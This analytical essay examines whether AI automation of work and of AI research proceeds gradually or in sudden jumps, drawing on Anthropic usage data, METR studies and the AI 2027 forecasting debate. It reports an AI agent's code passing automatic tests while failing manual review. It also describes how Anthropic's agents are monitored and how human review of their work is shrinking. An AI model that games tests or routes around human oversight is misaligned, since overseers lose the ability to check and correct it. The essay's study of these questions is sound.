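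Suppose a job has five steps in a fixed order. A person takes ten minutes per step, so the job takes 50 minutes. A machine takes one minute per step but can't do the third. Each transfer between person and machine takes 20 minutes. If the machine does every step it can, the job takes four minutes of machine time, ten minutes of human time and 40 minutes of transfers, or 54 minutes. If the machine does only the first two steps, the job takes 52 minutes. The firm therefore leaves all five steps to the person, although the machine is ten times as fast at four of them.

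Then the machine learns the third step and can do the whole job in five minutes, without any transfers. One new skill has automated five steps and made the job ten times as fast. If transfers had been free, the firm would already have cut the job to 14 minutes, and the last skill would have made it only 2.8 times as fast. If each transfer had taken five minutes, the job would have taken 24 minutes, and the last skill would have made it 4.8 times as fast. In this example, partial help saves time only if each transfer takes less than 18 minutes.

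AT&T faced the same kind of cost when it had to connect manual and automatic telephone exchanges. For AI, this means that better ways of passing work between people and machines can do as much to prevent a jump to full replacement as better models can. It also suggests that jumps are most likely in work where the machine can't do a step in the middle and the person doing that step needs to know everything that came before.

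Partial automation can also make workers harder to replace because, in Gans and Goldfarb's model, it gives them more time for the remaining tasks. Suppose a worker divides an eight-hour day equally among four tasks, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it. Once machines do three of the tasks, the worker can spend all eight hours on the fourth and do it four times as well. A machine would then have to do that task more than four times as well as the worker originally did to improve on the result.

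If the firm had never adopted partial help, a machine that could do all four tasks would only have to match a worker who spends two hours on each. High integration costs can therefore bring full replacement forward, because they keep partial help out and leave the worker dividing their time among tasks that a machine could have taken.

### Incentives to replace people

The timing also depends on what developers try to build. Brynjolfsson argues that technologists, executives and policy-makers have "excess incentives for automation rather than augmentation", where augmentation means helping people do more. If he is right, developers will put too little effort into tools that help people, and good ones will arrive later.

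He argues that technologists favour copying human abilities because the goal is clear and human performance proves that it is possible. Executives favour replacing workers because labour is the biggest item in almost every company's budget, and cutting costs within a firm is often easier than finding new customers. Replacing a person with a machine on a single task also spares managers from redesigning the rest of the work, and they can easily test whether it helped. He thinks the market doesn't correct this preference, because the firm that replaces a worker doesn't pay for the harm to that worker's family and town.

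Brynjolfsson thinks this preference is a mistake even if judged only by output. He imagines that the ancient Greeks had machines to do all their work, including herding sheep, making clay pots and repairing carts. They would have had plenty of leisure, but nothing like modern living standards, because most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services. He makes the same point about bookshops. Robot cashiers would have saved an ordinary bookshop some wages, whereas Amazon changed how customers find and buy books.

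Only part of this supports Aschenbrenner. Managers who like simple swaps will welcome a drop-in AI worker, and may hold off reorganising if they expect one soon. But replacing people with machines one task at a time is a gradual way to automate a job, and Brynjolfsson calls automating a whole job "often brutally difficult". His bookshop example also suggests that the easiest changes are worth the least. A firm that puts AI workers into its existing jobs saves on wages at once, but still has to reorganise to get the larger gains, as the companies in Anthropic's interviews found. The immediate jump in value could be much smaller than the difference between an ordinary firm and one designed around AI.

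### How people use AI now

Anthropic has published figures since early 2025 on whether people use Claude to help with a task or to do it for them. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) had Claude classify conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, its chat service, from December 2024 and January 2025. They used five patterns:

| Pattern | What the person does | Anthropic's grouping |
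|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a whole task | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Reports results, such as error messages, until the task is done | Automation |
| Task iteration | Improves a piece of work together with the AI | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for an explanation | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks the AI to check their work | Augmentation |

By this grouping, 57% of conversations were augmentation and 43% automation. Later in 2025, Anthropic reported that automation made up 77% of business use through the API, which connects Claude to a business's own software, compared with about 50% on Claude.ai.

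The balance on Claude.ai has changed little since then. Augmentation made up 52% of conversations in November 2025 and 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening*. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that augmentation had also risen slightly in API traffic. PPC Land reported a sharp fall in API automation over the same period but attributed it to a change in how workflows were classified, so the fall may not reflect a change in what businesses do.

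The latest release, Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), tracks usage by the hour, labels what each conversation produces, and includes the first results of a survey on how AI is changing people's work. It groups ordinary chats with those in Cowork, Anthropic's tool for delegating office work to an agent, as "Claude conversations", so a share of that total doesn't describe the same activity as the original 57%.

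### Why another count gives 78.7%

In *The AI Skills Shift*, Jadhav and Danve (2026) used Anthropic's data on 3,364 tasks and concluded that 78.7% of interactions were augmentation. They counted only directive use, at 21.3%, as automation. They treated feedback loops, another 32.5%, as people refining the AI's work, and so counted them as augmentation. Anthropic counts feedback loops as automation, which changes the split to 53.8% automation and 46.2% augmentation.

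Feedback loops can reasonably be classed as either automation or augmentation. In a typical one, someone runs a program that Claude has written, copies the error message into the chat and asks for a correction. The person still takes part, so the work isn't fully automated, but they contribute little judgement, and an agent that can run the program itself no longer needs them. These conversations are closer to automation if the aim is to measure how much people now add, but they belong with augmentation if the aim is to count how many still involve a person at every turn.

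### What the shares cannot show

Handa and colleagues could not see what people did after a conversation ended. One person who asks Claude for a complete report may paste it into an email unread, while another may spend a day rewriting it. The first has automated the task and the second has used Claude as an aid, but both conversations count as directive. Handa and colleagues think the true share of augmentation may be higher for this reason.

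Augmentation's share of Claude.ai conversations can rise because firms automate more. Suppose that 52 of every 100 conversations are augmentation and 48 are automation. If firms then move the work done in ten of the automated conversations into their own software, augmentation makes up 52 of the remaining 90, or 58%, although nobody is using Claude more collaboratively than before.

A share of conversations also doesn't reflect how much work each one involves or whether Claude succeeds. A request to fix one sentence and a request to do a week's analysis each count once, even if Claude completes only the first. Anthropic found in January 2026 that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer.

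Most importantly, the figures describe how people use AI when they use it, while Aschenbrenner's objection is about how much possible help they haven't yet adopted. The same early data are more informative about adoption. About 36% of occupations showed some use of Claude for at least a quarter of their tasks, but only about 4% did for at least three quarters. These figures are nearly two years old and cover only one company's chat service, excluding its business customers, so they understate total use. They also count a task once a handful of people have used Claude for it, so they overstate how far help has spread within an occupation.

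Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* models the American economy in 2030 and lets readers choose separately how capable AI will be and how extensively people will use it. For Aschenbrenner's jump to happen, capability must get far ahead of use, and use must then catch up quickly. The split between augmentation and automation could stay at 53 to 47 throughout.

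## Is AI research being automated step by step?

Sudden automation of AI research would matter more to forecasters than sudden automation of any other work, because it would speed up every later improvement in AI. Slow adoption is also a weaker explanation for gradual automation in AI research than in other fields, since AI companies can use their strongest models before anyone else has them. Most of the published figures come from Anthropic. They are detailed but may not be typical of other AI companies.

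### From slower programmers to machine-written code

In early 2025 METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they had expected it to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%. In the driving model, people switch off a useless aid, but these programmers kept using one because they believed it was helping.

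METR also ran an AI agent on a few of the same tasks. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), the agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review, so someone would have had to fix it.

These results are now out of date. In METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), newer models did seem to speed programmers up, but METR could no longer measure the gain reliably, because programmers left out tasks they expected AI to speed up. For example, AI might make three of a programmer's ten tasks ten times as fast and hardly affect the others. If the programmer keeps those three out of the trial, METR measures almost no gain.

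Claude's share of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By September 2026 it was more than 90%, according to a company securities filing that Infobae reported on in October in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. Anthropic's code went from almost entirely human-written to almost entirely machine-written in about a year and a half, and people directed and reviewed the work throughout.

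### Why a share of code is not a share of progress

Suppose an engineer writes 100 lines of code a day and keeps doing so after Claude starts writing another 900. Claude now writes 90% of the code, but it hasn't taken over any of the engineer's work. The gain depends on what the extra 900 lines are worth.

Some of Anthropic's extra code is work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic probably would not have paid someone to spend four years on them, so they did not save four years of planned work.

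Code per engineer is a misleading measure for the same reason. Anthropic found that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In its October filing, the company reported that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level.

Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own view, analysed what an eightfold rise in code might imply about research. One example in a discussion of his analysis was a team that spends half its time on work other than coding, and whose projects each need a fixed amount of both. Even if coding took no time, the team could finish only twice as many projects and would write only twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore means at least one of these assumptions is wrong. AI may have sped up the other work too, or the team may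 now write more code for each useful result. One participant said easier coding let people test more product ideas, but they found good ones about as often as before.

Staff estimates of their own productivity have problems too. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people are poor at answering such questions. The programmers in the 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down.

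### How much of the research does Claude lead?

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* came closer to measuring research itself by estimating how much of the company's research and development Claude performed. It used a scale that the research group Epoch AI had proposed, ranging from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Near the top of the scale, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise.

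Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026). Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. So in at least 64% of the work, Claude collaborated with people without leading.

As AI Impacts would expect, almost all the work passed through a stage in which AI helped people before Claude began to lead a growing part of it. The share of work Claude led rose quickly, by about 25 percentage points in six months, but the rise was spread over many kinds of task. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July records and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Each kind of task could switch abruptly while the total rose smoothly, just as American telephone service changed gradually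 although each town switched in minutes.

One weakness of the estimate is that Claude rated its own work. One copy studied how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate copy assigned the levels. If Claude overrates AI's contribution, it would overstate the figure for every month, but not necessarily the growth. The fact that AI leads 26% of the tasks also does not mean it produces 26% of the progress, because the remaining tasks may limit how fast the research can go.

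### How much faster is progress?

A takeoff depends most on how quickly the models themselves improve. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic invited METR to investigate this and that METR spent about 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing staff. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work, though they give it access to their models.

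METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the tests, and it falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

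Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single step up with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The same history looks like a lasting acceleration when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. A company that releases only some of its models can therefore make steady progress look like a jump to outsiders.

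METR ruled out faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) as the cause. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from this that AI's help alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7.

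To double AI progress, researchers must work much more than twice as fast, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find ways to use that power better. If only the second source of progress speeds up, it has to provide all of the increase. Suppose each source used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To raise the total from two units to four while computing power still contributes one, software improvements must triple from one unit to three. If software had contributed two thirds of earlier progress, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

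Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally:

pace of software improvement = √(researchers' labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, tripling the pace of software progress takes nine times as much labour. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts the necessary speed-up at perhaps ten times. This is close to the 12 times that Anthropic staff informally report, but her calculation is very rough. Her starting range of two to three times for software gives a range of four to nine times for labour, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

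| Measure at Anthropic | Latest figure | Why it is not the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Code Claude writes | Over 90% | Cheap code adds to the total |
| Code per engineer | Over 45 times the 2024 level | Much of it may be worth little |
| Speed-up that staff report | About 12 times | Experiments still need computing power |
| Research and development Claude leads | 26% | Other tasks may set the pace |
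| Improvement of models on well-specified tasks | About twice the earlier pace | Closest measure, but covers tasks with clear answers |

### What limits the pace now?

Computing power is the limit on AI research that more skilled AI does not directly remove. Some economists expected it to prevent a large acceleration, because faster researchers would still have to wait for their experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's result rules out the strong form of that view, because progress roughly doubled when labour sped up but computing power did not. He still thinks it plausible that computing power will become a tighter limit later.

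Better judgement can make experiments more informative. In Cotra's formula, making every experiment twice as informative would have the same effect as doubling the computing power for experiments, and would speed up software improvement by about 40%.

Choosing what to work on is a broader decision than choosing an experiment. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that in about 400,000 programming sessions up to April 2026, people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Anthropic also had Claude work on a safety problem, whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable result. A team of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.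 The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

Another of Anthropic's tests suggests that people and Claude had different strengths in the spring of 2026. The company found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour and asked models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher about 20% of the time. A person who knew when to take the model's advice would have done better than either alone, but recognising those moments in advance is difficult. The safety project is stronger evidence that AI can choose experiments by itself,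 at least when people have chosen the problem, because the agents designed every experiment.

The clearest human limit is code review, which Anthropic reported became a new bottleneck as Claude produced more code. It recognised this as a case of Amdahl's law. Staff also had far more ideas and projects than they could pursue. Yet METR found no obvious obstacle that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. METR's reasons are hard to assess because Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

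### Is human review disappearing in one step?

Dropping a requirement that a person read every line of code could bring a large jump if Anthropic still had one, but the volume of code suggests that detailed human reading has already become less common. If an engineer spent 10% of the week reviewing code in 2024, reading 45 times as much at the same speed would take four and a half weeks of work every week. Engineers must be reading faster, reading less of the code, or relying on AI to tell them what matters.

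Anthropic has added an AI reviewer that reads proposed code changes and looks for bugs before anyone merges them. In a test on old code, the company found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its Claude.ai service. People had missed all these bugs, so AI adds something to human review. The test doesn't establish that AI could replace human review, which would depend on how many bugs people catch that the AI misses.

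The supervision of Anthropic's agents is also mostly automatic. One system checks actions before the agents carry them out, and in August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000. Another examines finished work and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look. People see only the 50 or so most serious, according to IT之家. Because this human check comes after the agents have acted, ending it would remove a safeguard and barely speed up the work.

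People therefore seem to be leaving routine review gradually, as radiologists did in the mammography trials. A jump is more likely at decisions that all other work still has to wait for, such as whether to start a large training run. The size of the jump would still depend on computing power. Suppose a new model takes 120 days at human speed: 60 days of computing, 50 days of work that AI can speed up, and ten days of decisions that people must make. The table shows what happens if AI later takes over those decisions at the same speed as the rest of its work.

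| AI's speed | Days of computing | Total with human decisions | Total without | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times human | 60 | 75 days | 66 days | 1.1 times |
| 100 times human | 60 | 70.5 days | 60.6 days | 1.2 times |
| 100 times human | 6 | 16.5 days | 6.6 days | 2.5 times |

When computing takes 60 days and human decisions take ten, removing people saves little time, however fast the AI is. If better-chosen experiments cut the computing to six days, the human decisions become the main delay. Skill at choosing experiments speeds up progress while people are still involved, but it also increases what a company could gain by leaving them out.

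### The dispute over AI 2027

The best-known forecast of fast AI research is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. Its supporting analysis estimates how long people would need to reach each of several milestones without help from AI or more computing power, and how much AI would shorten that time. The milestones include a *superhuman coder*, which can do any coding task that the best engineer at an AI company can, but faster and more cheaply. A *superhuman AI researcher* can do the best researcher's whole job faster and more cheaply, and a *superintelligent AI researcher* is vastly better than the best human researcher. *Superintelligence* is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

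The next table gives the median estimates. The third column is the human time divided by the speed-up at the start of each stage, which overstates the forecast's durations because AI keeps improving during the stage. The last column applies Amdahl's law.

| Stage | Time for people alone | Time with AI's help | Most work that could stay at human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 3.4 years | 8 months, at 5 times the speed | 20% |
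| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 years | 9 months, at 25 times | 4% |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 5 months, at 250 times | 0.4% |

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Steve Newman (2025) doubted that so little work would remain slow. AI research includes running experiments, collecting and cleaning data, designing tests, managing training runs and checking safety. Some fields may need their own experts to judge a model's answers. He expected some of these activities to be hard to automate and to slow the rest, and noted that slow steps often start to limit a system when engineers try to make it only twice as fast.

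*AI 2027* argued that AI could more than double progress by choosing much better experiments, even if researchers spend half their time running them and AI cannot speed that up at all. Newman replied that this works only if progress is the product of a few factors, so that a gain in one can make up for a lack of gain in another. He also expected AI to be able to run experiments long before it could choose good ones. AI did learn to program first, but by April 2026 Claude agents had designed every experiment in Anthropic's safety project.

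The forecast's defenders had a more basic objection, that Newman had misread the milestones. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, explained that AI reaches a milestone only when even its weakest relevant ability is good enough not to hold up the work. A superhuman AI researcher would probably have to be competitive with the best people at basically everything except vision. An AI that still couldn't judge data or design tests well enough would not have reached the milestone, so those weaknesses could not prevent a 25-fold speed-up after it.

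Newman agreed that his argument from Amdahl's law had mostly depended on his misunderstanding, and he no longer expected slow human steps to limit the speed-up once AI reached a milestone. But he thought that such demanding milestones might take longer to reach. He still found the highest speed-ups hard to believe, and wanted someone to list everything that goes into building a new model.

Another defender asked Newman to imagine an AI company with only 300 researchers, who think and type a hundred times more slowly than real ones and are no better than the average American machine learning researcher. Even with the same computing power as OpenAI, the defender argued, this company would surely progress far more slowly than OpenAI. If worse and slower researchers would delay progress that much, much better and faster ones should speed it up a lot. Newman answered that his doubts were about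 activities other than thinking, writing code and analysing data, and the comparison leaves those other activities out.

The defence keeps the speed-ups but moves the difficulty to an earlier date. The uneven skills argument also applies again, because AI reaches the milestone only when its weakest research ability is good enough. Lifland expected the abilities to arrive closer together than Newman did. He argued that coding projects lasting months involve vague goals and unclear intermediate results, so an AI that can manage them will have most of the skills that research needs. If he is right, the last ability will arrive soon after the others, and the resulting jump will be small.

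Newman proposed checking whether AI was speeding up a steadily wider range of research tasks with less supervision, or only a fixed set. Anthropic's figures suggest the range is widening. By August 2026, Claude was collaborating on or leading more than 90% of the work, and the part it led was growing quickly. This counts against Newman's expectation that some steps would stay slow, although the last few per cent of the work matter most for speed-ups of 25 times or more.

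Passing such a milestone would not necessarily mean that people had stopped doing AI research. Lifland and colleagues now define the superhuman AI researcher milestone roughly as the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers with no AI. This compares AI alone with people alone, so the company might still keep people if they and AI did better together than AI did alone.

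### Fast progress without a jump

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%. It gives about a 25% chance that this would take less than a year and about a 50% chance that it would take less than three years. In a three-year transition, the share AI could automate would grow by an average of about 27 percentage points a year. That growth could come from many small advances, but most institutions would have little time to react.

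Anthropic's measure covers one company's research rather than all cognitive tasks, and Claude can lead a task without fully automating it. Still, the measure rose by 25 points in half a year. If it kept rising at that rate, Claude would lead all of the company's research and development by early 2028.

Forecasters have shortened their estimates several times this year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explained that the group's forecasts had become only slightly shorter by August. METR's assessment then changed them substantially. Progress accelerated smoothly rather than in a jump, but it still surprised the group. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance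 that progress would be 1.7 times as fast by November. Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, and put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

Whether progress keeps accelerating after full automation depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Suppose AI's ability doubles in the first year. Ten doublings would take about four and a half years if each took 20% less time than the one before, but about 26 years if each took 20% more. Davidson asks which of these patterns AI research would follow without additional computing power. METR's findings moved him towards the accelerating one, but he still thinks either is possible and is less confident than Lifland's group. Even without continuing acceleration, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three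 times as fast.

A safety plan that waits for full automation could miss most of the gradual automation that comes before it. In its May review, METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. By November, METR thought it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although it agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

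Whether very fast progress looks smooth or sudden depends on how often it is measured. *AI 2027* estimates that superintelligence would speed up AI progress 2,000-fold. At that rate, ten years of progress at the human pace would take less than two days. Anyone comparing models a month apart would see an enormous jump, even if progress was smooth from hour to hour.
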